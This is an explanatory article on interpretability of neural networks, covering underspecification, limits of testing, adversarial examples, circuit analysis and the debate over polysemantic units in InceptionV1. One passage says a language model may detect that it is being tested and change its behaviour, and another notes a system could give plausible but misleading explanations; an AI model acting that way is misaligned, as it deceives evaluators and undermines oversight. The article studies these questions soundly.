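# What counts as interpreting a machine-learning model: looking inside it, watching it in use, or attacking it

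## Three ways of studying what a trained model has learned

Interpretability is the part of machine-learning research that tries to explain in human terms what a trained model has learned and how it arrives at its outputs. Researchers study the numbers inside the model (inspection), watch how it handles inputs in ordinary use (observation), or search for inputs that make it fail (attack). They disagree over which of the three counts as interpretation, partly because "what the model has learned" can mean at least five different things.

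### What a trained network is

Most of these models are neural networks, which perform calculations in layers. A photograph, for example, enters as a list of numbers giving the amount of red, green and blue at each pixel. Each layer combines the numbers from the previous layer into a new list. In an image classifier, the last layer gives one score per category, and the category with the highest score is the answer.

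The smallest piece of the calculation is a unit, or neuron. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, write what a single unit $j$ computes as

$$a_j = \rho\Big(\sum_i a_i w_{ij} + b_j\Big)$$

The $a_i$ are the inputs from earlier units, the $w_{ij}$ are weights that set how much each input counts, $b_j$ is a constant, and $\rho$ is a simple function, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose $\rho$ is that function, the inputs are 0.5 and 2, the weights are 3 and −1, and the constant is 1. The sum is 1.5 − 2 + 1 = 0.5, so the unit outputs 0.5. If the first input drops to 0.1, the sum is −0.7 and the unit outputs zero.

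After training, the weights (including the constants) stay the same for every photograph, while the results $a_j$, called activations, change with each input. In the convolutional networks common in image recognition, a unit repeats one small calculation across the whole picture, so it produces a map of activations instead of a single number.

Developers choose the layout of the layers, a collection of training examples and a measure of error, but they don't set the weights by hand. The weights start out random. A program then runs examples through the network, works out which small change to each weight would reduce the error, makes those changes, and repeats this a very large number of times. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), says that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of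 a large language model* (2025) likewise says that the strategies of the company's own model, Claude, "arrive inscrutable to us". A developer can print out every weight and record every activation, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain, and still not know what the numbers mean.

### Three researchers and a horse classifier

Suppose a company has trained a network to name the animal in a photograph, and three researchers want to know what it has learned about horses.

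Inspection means looking inside the network. A researcher might look for a unit whose activation rises whenever a horse is in the picture, or synthesise an image that maximises that unit's activation. She might train a probe, a small separate classifier that takes only the activations as input, to tell whether the horse has a rider. Or she might set the unit's activation to zero and check whether the "horse" score falls. All of this requires access to the network's internals, which companies often don't grant for the models they sell. *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022) calls such methods "inner" interpretability. It surveys more than 300 works, focusing on these methods and leaving aside black-box and adversarial techniques, though it acknowledges that those are valuable too.

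Her colleague observes the model in use, without looking inside it or trying to provoke errors. He collects the sort of photographs that customers upload, records the model's answers, and sorts the mistakes into groups, such as foals, horses in snow, and horses half hidden by a fence. He may notice that the model also labels pictures of an empty show-jumping course "horse".

A researcher who attacks a model tries to make it produce mistakes. She might take a photograph that the network classifies correctly and use a program to adjust the pixels, by amounts too small for a person to see, until the network wrongly answers "dog". The altered photograph is called an adversarial example. She can find the right changes by trial and error from outside the network, or calculate them if she has the weights. Even if she uses the weights, her finding is still about an input and the output it produces.

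### Five meanings of "what the model has learned"

The three could come back with reports that seem to contradict one another and all be right, because they have answered different questions. "What the model has learned" can refer to:

1. Its outputs on familiar inputs. The classifier gives the right answer for 95 out of 100 new horse photographs of the kind it trained on.
2. Its outputs on every possible input. The classifier has some answer for any arrangement of pixels at all, including cartoons, X-rays and random noise.
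3. The features it relies on. The "horse" score collapses when an editor blurs the animal's outline and hardly moves when the editor blurs the field behind it.
4. The mechanism it runs. Early layers pick out edges, later ones combine edges into legs and necks, and the last layer adds up the evidence.
5. The information its activations carry. A probe can tell from a middle layer whether the horse faces left or right, even if that has no bearing on the answer.

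Familiar inputs are a tiny fraction of the possible ones. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for these networks, consists of 150,528 numbers. If each can take 256 values, there are $256^{150{,}528}$ possible images, a number with more than 362,000 digits. Any test set is a finite sample of these images, and adversarial examples come from the unsampled remainder. A high test score also doesn't show which features the model relies on. Lapuschkin and colleagues found that a horse classifier with excellent test results relied mainly on a source tag in the corner of some of the photographs.

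*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a complete record of a network's outputs, for every possible input, reveals its mechanism. It uses networks small enough to check exhaustively. Each network takes the position of one pixel and returns that pixel's colour, so running it over the whole grid draws a picture that records all its outputs. One of the networks draws a skull. It came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images over many generations by picking the ones they found interesting. The researchers gave a second network the same layout and random starting weights, then trained it in the conventional way to reproduce the skull until the two pictures looked identical.

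The two networks had little in common internally. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists. In the trained copy, the two sides become symmetric only at the output layer, after 12 layers of what the researchers describe as patchwork. Turning a single weight up or down in the bred network could open the skull's mouth or make it wink, while doing so in the copy only smeared the image. Kumar and colleagues argue that, even if the outputs agree everywhere, these differences matter once someone wants the network to learn something further, because a network that represents symmetry once can reuse it. That is plausible for the skull, but for large models it remains a hypothesis, which is how they present it.

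Mechanism is also the hardest of the five to pin down. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small networks to add on a clock face, where 10 + 3 makes 1, except that their clock had 59 hours. The networks placed the numbers around a circle, so that the two numbers to add, $a$ and $b$, sat at angles $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Some networks, the researchers concluded, add the angles. That takes multiplication, since $\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$, and they called it the Clock algorithm. Others use what they called the Pizza algorithm and average the two points, which gives

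$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\cos\alpha+\cos\beta,\ \sin\alpha+\sin\beta) = \cos\tfrac{\alpha-\beta}{2}\,\Big(\cos\tfrac{\alpha+\beta}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{\alpha+\beta}{2}\Big)$$

The midpoint lies on a line through the centre whose angle depends only on the sum, so a network can work out the answer from that angle. But the factor in front shrinks towards zero as the two numbers approach opposite sides of the circle, so a network using this method should score the right answer more weakly there. One of the networks showed this pattern. After the researchers isolated a single circle in it, a formula with the shrinking factor accounted for about 99% of the variation in its output scores, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula.

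Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) reject this conclusion in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They grouped all the units that take part in each learned representation, studied each group as one geometrical object across hundreds of circuits, and found that both kinds of network implement the same algorithm. Two teams with full access to tiny networks therefore disagree about whether there is one mechanism or two. The later team has the broader sample, but part of the disagreement may be over how much two calculations can differ and still count as the same algorithm.

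A model can carry information about a feature without relying on it. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) tested image networks on pictures that combine the shape of one thing with the surface of another, such as a knife with elephant skin. One was ResNet-50, a widely used network, trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. When its answer matched either the shape or the texture, it matched the shape 19.5% of the time. For AlexNet, an older network, the figure was 28.2%. Yet the researchers could extract more information about shape from the later layers of an ImageNet-trained network than its answers reflected. Similarly, in language research, *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports that a model's activations can encode linguistic properties of a sentence that its task doesn't need.

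Some of that information doesn't come from training. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) reports the same kind of decoding on networks with their random starting weights. The test images showed a large letter made of small copies of another letter. A decoder using the final convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet could identify either the large or the small letter more than 60% of the time, compared with 4.3% by guessing. On another set of images, it could identify colour perfectly. A researcher who finds shape information in a trained network's activations therefore needs to run the same probe on an untrained copy before attributing that information to training.

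### Lipton's analysis

Researchers were using the word "interpretable" just as loosely a decade ago. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) observed that they often claimed their models were interpretable without defining the term. He wrote that either everybody agreed on a definition that nobody had written down, or the term was ill-defined and the claims had something "quasi-scientific" about them. His reading of the literature suggested the latter.

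Lipton began by asking why people want models to be interpretable. The usual ways of scoring a model need only its predictions and the right answers. If people also ask for an interpretation, they must want something that the score doesn't measure. Lipton found that they wanted quite different things: trust, causal knowledge, fairness, or assurance that the model would work under new conditions. Their proposals for meeting these demands fell into two groups.

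Transparency concerns how the model works, and Lipton distinguished three levels of it. A model is simulatable if a person could work through the whole calculation from the input and weights in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if every input, weight and intermediate step has its own intuitive meaning. A training procedure is algorithmically transparent if one can prove, for instance, that it always settles on a single solution.

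After-the-fact explanation, which Lipton called post-hoc interpretability, gives useful information about a model without necessarily revealing how it works. The explanation might be a written justification, a picture, a map of the pixels that most affect one answer, or a list of similar past cases. Lipton noted that people explain themselves only in this way, since nobody can trace a decision through a brain. He also warned that a system optimised to satisfy its audience could produce plausible but misleading explanations.

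The split undermined the common opinion that simple linear models are interpretable and deep networks are not. Nobody can simulate a linear model with many thousands of inputs by hand. Its weights can also be misleading. For example, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age or weak immunity. Lipton asked anyone who calls a model interpretable to first define the term and then show that the model meets the definition.

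Lipton's two groups don't correspond to inspection, observation and attack. For example, synthesising an image that excites a hidden unit requires access to the network's internals, but he classes it as after-the-fact explanation because the image gives a clue to what the network has learned without showing the calculation.

### Deciding whether to trust a model

People who hand a decision over to a machine usually care which cases it gets wrong and whether it will stay accurate once people act on its predictions. Lipton pointed out that if trust meant only confidence that a model scores well, a sufficiently accurate model would earn it and interpretation would serve no purpose. His example is a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and rated patients who also had asthma as safer than others. This was correct on the hospital records because asthmatic patients had received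 more aggressive treatment. If doctors had used the model to decide who needed treatment urgently, those patients would have received less of it, and the prediction would have stopped being true. Testing the model on more records of the same kind would not have exposed the problem, so someone had to find out that having asthma lowered a patient's predicted risk.

Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, support the point with the example of a doctor who consults a model about a baffling case. A score of 95% on a benchmark of diagnoses is of little help to her, since two models can share that score while one of them relies on superficial cues. She could check how the model has done on similar cases, but which cases are similar depends on what is causing the illness, and that is what she is using the model to find out. Queloz and Beckmann conclude that only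 something that persists from one case to the next can justify her trust, and that she has to look for it in the process that produces the answers. The argument is strong because the case is unusual. A clinic that reads thousands of routine scans, and learns within weeks which readings were wrong, has much better grounds for relying on the model's record.

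## What each method could establish in principle

Some limits on inspection, observation and attack follow from logic alone, and a model with two weights is enough to show them.

### A classifier with two weights

Suppose a developer collects 1,000 training photographs: 500 of horses, all standing on grass, and 500 of camels, all standing on sand. To keep the arithmetic easy, let the model receive only two numbers per photograph. The first, $s$, describes the animal's shape and equals +1 for a horse and −1 for a camel. The second, $b$, describes the background and equals +1 for grass and −1 for sand. The model computes

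$$\text{score} = w_s s + w_b b$$

and answers "horse" if the score is positive and "camel" if it is negative. Training pushes the score towards +1 for horses and −1 for camels.

| Rule | $w_s$ | $w_b$ | Horse on grass | Camel on sand | Horse on sand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use the shape | 1 | 0 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Use the background | 0 | 1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Average the two | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1 | −1 | 0 |

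All three rules get every training photograph right, with identical scores, so no measure of error on those photographs can rank them. The same is true of any other pair of weights that add up to 1. Researchers call this underspecification, meaning that the data and the training objective don't determine which of many rules the model learns. Adding another million photographs of horses on grass and camels on sand wouldn't determine it either.

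Chance determines which weight ends up larger. Because $s$ and $b$ are equal in every training photograph, each training step changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference between them stays at its random starting value. A copy that starts with weights of 0.3 on $s$ and −0.1 on $b$ ends at 0.7 and 0.3. Another that starts at −0.2 and 0.4 ends at 0.2 and 0.8. The two copies agree on all 1,000 photographs, but the first labels a horse on sand as a horse and the second labels it as a camel.

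That one photograph is enough to separate the rules. Its score is $w_s - w_b$, and since the weights add up to 1, anyone who can see the score can solve for both weights. Someone who sees only the answer "horse" can rule out the background rule, but learns only that the shape weight is above 0.5.

Reading the weights gives the same information without a new photograph, and it also supports a claim about all inputs of this kind. If the weights are 0.7 and 0.3, and the background number always lies between −1 and +1, a horse's score is always at least 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The model will therefore recognise every horse, including horses on backgrounds nobody has tested.

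Inspecting a real network is much harder than this, because its inputs aren't labelled "shape" and "background". If every horse in the collection stands on grass, a researcher who finds a unit that is active for all of them can't tell whether it detects horses or grass, so she also needs a picture of a horse on sand. Researchers have proved that images synthesised to activate a unit are unreliable guides to what it detects unless one assumes a lot about the network, so synthesis doesn't solve the problem in general.

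Underspecification can occur even without two inputs that always agree. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, give the example of a V-shaped curve, $y = |x|$, and a zigzag that repeats the same V forever. The curves are identical between −1 and 1, so even unlimited data from that interval fits both. At $x = 2$, the first curve is at 2 and the second is at 0. They add that there may be no single best choice between such rules, or that the best choice may depend on what the experimenter intended.

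### What a clean test run shows

Now suppose that an observer tests a classifier on $N$ new photographs and it gets all of them right. If the true failure rate is $p$ and the photographs are independent of one another, the chance of a clean run is $(1-p)^N$. By the usual 95% standard, the observer can rule out any failure rate that would make a clean run less likely than 5%. The borderline rate is

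$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{N} \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

For $N$ = 10,000 this comes to 0.0003, or about one failure in 3,300 photographs. That is a strong result for many purposes, but a service that handles a million photographs a day could pass this test and still make 300 mistakes a day. The observer would need three million tests without a failure to bring the bound down to one in a million.

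The calculation holds only for inputs from the same source as the test. The copy with weights of 0.2 and 0.8 passes all 10,000 tests if the photographs show horses on grass and camels on sand, and the bound of 0.03% is correct for photographs of that sort. But if 1% of customers' photographs show horses on sand, the model fails on that 1%, which is more than 30 times the bound, and the test results would not reveal this. The test inputs must also be independent. If the model gets one frame of a video right, it will probably get the next one right as well, so 10,000 frames from a dozen videos provide much less evidence than 10,000 separate photographs.

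With language models, both conditions are hard to meet. Barez and colleagues point out that developers train these models on text from across the web, which may include the test questions, and that even one copy of a benchmark in the training text can inflate the score. They also warn that a model may detect signs that it is being tested and change its behaviour. In either case, the test inputs no longer represent those the model will receive in use.

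Inspection usually runs into the same sampling limit. Few networks are as simple as the two-weight model, so a researcher who claims that a network runs a certain algorithm has to check the claim on examples. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, build this into their definition of a valid interpretation. They treat the proposed algorithm as a program with as many steps as the network has parts, and they require four things of it:

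1. After each step, the program's running result matches what the network has computed so far.
2. Each step matches its part of the network when both start from the network's own activations.
3. The network's output stays the same if the program replaces everything up to a given point.
4. The output also stays the same if the program replaces a single part.

Each requirement may fail on at most a small fraction $\epsilon$ of inputs from a stated source. The researchers estimate that fraction from a sample and give a confidence interval, as an observer would for a failure rate. Checking the steps one at a time isn't enough, because errors can add up. If each of ten steps is wrong on 1% of inputs, the whole program could be wrong on as many as 10%.

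### Counterexamples and failed searches

The claim that a model always recognises a horse covers every possible photograph of one, so a single photograph of a horse that the model labels a camel refutes it. This holds however the attacker found the photograph, however many attempts failed first, and however unlikely the photograph is to turn up in use. Attack is therefore the easiest way to disprove a claim that a model always does something.

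A counterexample shows that a model's failure rate isn't zero, but not whether failures are common or what rule produced the mistake. If a model labels a horse on sand "camel", it might use only the background, or it might give the background a weight of 0.8 and the animal a weight of 0.2. If the photograph is also brighter than the training pictures, the model might be relying on brightness. To find the reason, an attacker has to change one thing at a time.

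When an attack fails, the result is much harder to use. Ten thousand failed attempts don't give the attacker a bound of 3/10,000, because that formula applies only to random samples, and an attacker picks each attempt deliberately, often based on the last one. The attempts show only that this search method found nothing with this much effort, and someone with a better program may still succeed.

A failed search proves the "always" claim only if it covered every input. Checking every input is easy for the two-weight model, where shape and background can combine in only four ways, but infeasible for ordinary colour photographs. The alternative is a proof that covers all inputs at once, such as the calculation that a horse's score can't fall below 0.4. In this case the proof required inspecting the model's weights, and an attack could not have supplied it.

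For claims about what a model can do, the asymmetry is reversed. A language model that explains how to pick a particular lock even once has that ability, but one that never does so in testing may just have been asked badly. Barez and colleagues therefore list verifying that a capability is absent among the tasks for which researchers most need to look inside a model. But they also say that such analyses are often incomplete and may find one pathway behind a behaviour while missing others, so finding no trace of an ability inside a network doesn't prove its absence either.

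### One hundred copies of BERT

Underspecification would matter less if training on real data usually led to the same rule. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) tested this by taking one pretrained BERT, Google's 2018 language model, and training 100 copies of it further on the same task. The copies differed only in the random starting weights of a small classifier on top and the order of the training examples.

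The task was to read two sentences and decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. The examples came from a large collection called MNLI. On 9,815 new examples from the same source, all 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. They also tended to make the same mistakes, with 6,526 examples that every copy got right and 526 that every copy got wrong. On average, two copies gave the same answer 93.1% of the time.

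The researchers then tested the copies on a second collection, HANS, designed to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from the same words. It usually works on MNLI, but "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs with subject and object swapped like this, the worst copy got 0% right and the best 66%, where guessing would give 50%. Across all the HANS examples where this shortcut gives the wrong answer, scores ranged from 5% to 55%.

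Like the horse on sand, these sentence pairs separate two cues that usually occur together. In MNLI, shared words and real implication mostly coincide, so a model can score about 84% by relying on either or on some mixture. Details as slight as the order of the examples affected which mixture a copy learned. The effect isn't limited to BERT. McCoy and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on a symbol-replacement task in which 50 copies of a network all scored above 99% on the standard test but ranged from close to 0% to over 90% on the most variable of the harder tests.

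Results on the other five main categories of HANS were fairly consistent across copies. Every copy failed on passive sentences, with a top score of 4%, so even the best copies had not mastered the grammar. BERT is also very small by current standards, and the researchers suggest that training data covering more kinds of sentence might reduce the variation. The experiment establishes that models with nearly identical scores can differ greatly, but it doesn't establish how often this happens in today's models.

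Later work found that the split also showed up in the weights. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) recounts how researchers divided the 100 copies into those that did relatively well on the shared-word examples and those that failed badly, and found that the two groups occupied separate "basins". Roughly, blending the weights of two copies from the same basin gives a model that still works, but the error rises on the way from one basin to the other. Someone who compared only the weights could discover that there were two families of solution, but would still need sentences like those in HANS to learn which family used grammar and which used shared words.

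### Identical pictures from different networks

HANS could distinguish the copies of BERT because they gave different answers to some sentences. If two networks give the same answer to every input, neither observation nor attack can tell them apart. The skull-drawing networks of Kumar and colleagues come close to giving identical answers. The image measures 256 by 256 pixels, so there are 65,536 inputs, and the trained copy was trained on all of them at each of 100,000 steps. Yet its internals remained a patchwork, unlike those of the bred network.

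The networks may not give exactly "the same output", because training reduced the difference between the pictures without forcing it to zero. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) describes the copy of another image from the same experiment, a butterfly, as "nearly identical" to the original. The networks also accept any coordinates, not just those of the 65,536 pixels, and their outputs may well differ between the pixels or beyond the edge of the picture, much as the V and the zigzag differ outside their shared interval.

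A more serious objection is that the apparent disorder may come from displaying the activations one unit at a time. A network can store a property such as "distance from the nose" in a combination of several units, so that each unit looks disordered on its own. Kumar and colleagues tested this by redrawing each layer along the directions in which its activations varied most. They also shifted many weights at once in random directions, which doesn't depend on how the units are divided up. As before, the bred network produced sensible variations of the skull and the trained copy didn't. These results make the objection unlikely, though they can't exclude every possible way of recombining the units.

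Lehman and Stanley, who both worked on the original study, tested whether the difference matters in practice even when nobody can see it in the outputs. They took networks that drew the skull and trained them to open its mouth and close it again, 30 times over, using only part of the picture as training data. Then they checked the rest of the picture. The bred network kept the face intact, while conventionally trained networks gradually corrupted it. When the new training instead added an arbitrary X to one side of the skull, the bred network degraded badly too, so its advantage held only for changes that suited its organisation.

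Their first targets came from adjusting a weight in the bred network itself, which could have given it an unfair advantage, so they repeated the test with an open mouth and a smaller nose drawn by an image-editing model. The bred network again forgot less. They report that some targets made this way worked better than others. Still, after further training, anyone can observe a difference between the networks that only inspection could reveal before.

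Conventional training doesn't always produce a patchwork. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the sparse wiring of a bred network, gave it new random weights and trained it conventionally. Its internal pictures were partly organised, and many had left-right symmetry. They got a similar effect in a densely connected network by repeatedly removing units that nearly duplicated others and retraining the rest, which cut one network from 5,477 weights to 343. The number of layers also had to suit the particular image, and organisation fell sharply with more or fewer. The outcome therefore depends on wiring and depth as well as the training method, and none of these can be identified from an output image such as a picture of a skull.

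### Many explanations of one small network

If outputs can't settle which mechanism a network runs, inspecting the network might. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether inspection leads to a single answer. They chose a network so small that they could list the possible explanations and test them one by one. It had two hidden layers of three units each and computed "exclusive or" (XOR), which takes two inputs that are each 0 or 1 and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1.

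Researchers generally explain a mechanism in one of two orders. Some first find the part of the network that performs the computation, known as a circuit, and then interpret its units. Méloux and colleagues followed this order by deleting every combination of units and connections they could and checking whether what remained still computed XOR. They found 85 circuits that did so perfectly. They then tried to describe each unit in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that fitted its activations. Each circuit allowed about 536 complete descriptions on average, or 45,543 in total.

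Other researchers start from a candidate algorithm and look for it in the network. Many algorithms compute XOR. For example, one checks whether at least one input is 1 and not both are, and another checks whether the first is 1 without the second or the second without the first. To test a candidate, researchers usually run the network on one input, replace some of its activations with those from another input, and see whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms and found 159 ways of matching them to the network's units that passed every such test, with both algorithms among the matches.

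They then repeated this on many networks. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit-first method and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm-first method. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match between an algorithm and their units, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. The circuit counts are underestimates because the researchers examined only the sparser circuits in the larger experiments.

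Some of these conflicts would not trouble an engineer, because Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even when they differ only in where they place the same algorithm in the network. The task is also unusually simple. It has only four possible inputs (apart from some added noise), so a unit's activations fall into a few clusters that many descriptions will fit. In line with this, the number of explanations fell when the researchers trained a network on several logic gates at once, though the decline levelled off after four gates.

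It is unclear whether the problem shrinks in large models. One larger network, which the researchers trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They accept that language models may be different, but argue that anyone who believes the problem goes away with size should show why. The long-running disagreement over how small networks add numbers suggests that the problem isn't limited to XOR.

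### Whether an explanation has to be unique

A network could have thousands of explanations even when every weight is known. The weights determine exactly what the network computes, but an explanation leaves out most of that computation to make the rest understandable, and there are many ways to choose what to leave out.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) identifies two problems, underspecification and overdetermination. Underspecification, which affects explanations as well as models, means that several accounts fit the same observations. Overdetermination means that a network contains several pathways that would each be enough to produce the behaviour. For example, a horse classifier might have two shape detectors, either of which can trigger the answer "horse". If a researcher deletes the first, the answer doesn't change, and she may conclude that the detector plays no role.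 Her colleague gets the same result by deleting the second. Each can also present the remaining detector as a complete circuit.

The paper recommends addressing underspecification by narrowing the set of explanations that researchers will accept, for instance by limiting how complicated they may be. It recommends more thorough interventions to address overdetermination. In the example, deleting both detectors at once would expose the arrangement. Méloux and colleagues note that simplicity alone won't always decide between explanations, since it would be strange to reject a quite different explanation because it involves one more unit. They see more promise in requiring researchers to account for the parts they left out and show that those parts have no effect.

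Another reply is that explanations don't have to be unique to be useful. Physicists can describe the same moving body with either Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which posit different underlying quantities but yield the same predictions. Méloux and colleagues offer this as a precedent. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* goes further and treats explanations as models to judge by how well they help people predict and control a system.

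This reply works if researchers say what they want the explanation for. Either circuit is enough to predict which photographs the two-detector network will label "horse", provided both detectors respond to the same photographs. But a researcher who wants to remove the network's ability to recognise horses needs to know about both circuits, because deleting the detector in one leaves the other running.

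## Pictures of what single units respond to

To find out what one unit of an image network detects, a researcher can look at pictures that activate it. She can search a collection of real photographs for them or have a program generate one.

### How researchers make the pictures

To find real photographs that strongly activate a unit, a researcher runs a whole collection through the network, records the unit's activation on each, and displays the few with the highest values, called top-activating examples. ImageNet's main training set holds about 1.28 million photographs, so a display of nine shows the top 0.0007%. Even if all nine show horses, the unit may be responding to the grass around them.

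Feature visualisation doesn't depend on what photographers happened to shoot. A program keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts the pixels of an image, looking for

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \big[\,a_u(x) - \lambda R(x)\,\big]$$

Here $a_u(x)$ is the activation of unit $u$ on image $x$. $R(x)$ is a penalty that grows as the image looks less natural, for instance when neighbouring pixels differ sharply, and $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts. The "arg max" is the image that makes the bracket as large as possible. The program searches for it in a loop:

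1. Start with an image of random noise.
2. Run the image through the network and calculate the bracket.
3. Work out, for every pixel, how fast the bracket would rise or fall if that pixel became slightly brighter.
4. Change all the pixels a little in the direction that raises the bracket.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop after some hundreds or thousands of rounds.

This is the training procedure turned round, with the pixels changing and the weights staying put.

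Without a penalty, the loop tends to fill the image with fine speckle that strongly activates the unit but doesn't look like anything recognizable. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) set out the version of the method that most later researchers used. It also shifts and rotates the image slightly between rounds, so that only patterns that survive these small movements can build up.

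The penalty itself affects what the picture shows. Suppose a unit receives two neighbouring pixels, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and computes $3x_1 - x_2 + 1$. It responds most when the first pixel is white and the second is black. If the program subtracts a penalty of $(x_1 - x_2)^2$, the best image has a white pixel next to a mid-grey one, with $x_2 = 0.5$. Someone looking at the result might conclude that the unit responds most to grey in that position, but the grey comes from the penalty.

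### Unit 4e:55

The best-known pictures of this kind come from InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that Google published in 2014. Olah and his co-authors had the program make several images for the same unit and gave it a higher score when the images differed. For unit 55 in layer 4e, some images looked like animal faces and others like car bodies.

Three years later, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) used this unit as their example of a polysemantic unit in *Zoom In*, an article that proposed to explain networks unit by unit and connection by connection. They reported that it fired for cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They interpreted the pictures as showing that the unit responded to whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts, rather than to some subtle property that all of them share.

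Such units are a serious obstacle to explaining a network this way. If a unit detects only cars, a strong connection from it to a later unit means that cars count as evidence for whatever the later unit detects. If it detects cats or cars, the same connection could mean two different things. A researcher therefore has very little basis for explaining a network with thousands of such units.

The leading explanation for polysemantic units was superposition. A network may be able to use far more features than it has units, so it represents each feature as a combination of activations across shared units. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates the idea with two units that represent five features. One way to do this is to space the features 72 degrees apart on a circle. To represent the feature at angle $\theta$, the network sets the first unit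 to $\cos\theta$ and the second to $\sin\theta$. A later unit can test for any feature by multiplying the first activation by that feature's cosine and the second by its sine, then adding the results.

If only the feature at 0° is present, the test for it gives 1, the tests for its two neighbours give 0.31, and the other two give −0.81. A later unit that ignores anything below 0.5 gets the right answer. But if the features at 0° and 144° are present together, the test for each gives 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, so the network misses both. It also wrongly detects the feature at 72°, because the test for that feature gives 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62. The scheme therefore saves units only if features seldom occur together. A researcher who looks at the first unit alone will see it go positive for three of the five features, which may be unrelated.

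*Zoom In* describes a unit in InceptionV1 that detects cars by combining windows, wheels and bodywork. In the next layer, its signal spreads to several units that mainly detect dogs. The researchers took this as evidence that the network was storing "car" across the dog units to save space. If they are right, researchers have to untangle the features before studying them. Much of the field turned to tools for doing so, chiefly sparse autoencoders, second networks trained to rewrite activations in terms of a larger set of features.

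### The V-shape reading

On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata, who had worked on *Zoom In* and since moved to the interpretability company Goodfire, withdrew the interpretation. He had looked again at the grid of cats and cars and asked what single thing it might show. According to a passage that thezvi quotes in *I Can See Everything*, it seemed obvious almost at once that the unit detects a V shape. A cat's face narrows towards the chin, and the front of a car seen at an angle comes to a similar point.

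A shared shape that someone notices in a grid of pictures is only a hypothesis, but this one can be tested on images that contain neither cats nor cars. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that a pool table's corner and a bullet train's pointed front also excite the unit, while round shapes inhibit it. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* adds V-shaped flames and foxes' faces to the images that excite it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* lists a dobermann's face and a snail's shell among the images that leave it inactive.

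The pool table and the flames count heavily against the 2020 reading, since neither shows a cat or a car. But whether "V shape" fully describes the unit depends on how strongly each image excites it. If a pool table produced a tenth of the activation that a cat does, 4e:55 would be better described as a detector of cats and cars that also responds weakly to similar shapes. Testing the unit on a drawing of a bare V, and on photographs of cats and cars from angles that hide the V, would help to separate the two descriptions. Cammarata has since moved partway toward the cat-and-car description. Head Topics reports that he revised his essay on 30 October to clarify that the unit does still detect cats and cars, with the V as the feature underlying both.

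In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1 altogether. He re-examined the circuit in which the car signal spreads to dog units. The storage theory requires a later unit to recover "car" from that combination of activations, and he says none does. To his knowledge, nobody has published a second circuit of the right form.

Cammarata blames poor design for most of the hard-to-interpret units in InceptionV1's late layers. He retrained the network with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and judged 99–100% of the units in the last layer easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that units in smaller networks were coarser, with one unit covering many kinds of car where a larger network had a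 separate unit for each. Superposition predicts instead that a smaller network will pack more unrelated things into each unit.

Cammarata mostly explains the remaining cases by a process he calls recursive generalisation, in which a unit starts responding to additional, related patterns during training. One unit in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. Anyone who saw only the finished unit might call it polysemantic, though each step makes sense. Another unit fired mostly on "pr" but also on strings of encoded web addresses and some Bengali. When Cammarata decoded the addresses, he found that they contained "pr" words too.

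*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the network's early layers, split some polysemantic units into simpler features, and found detectors for curves at angles that no single unit covered. This suggests that at least part of what InceptionV1 computes can't be described one unit at a time. Cammarata's argument could still be right, since it is mainly about the late layers.

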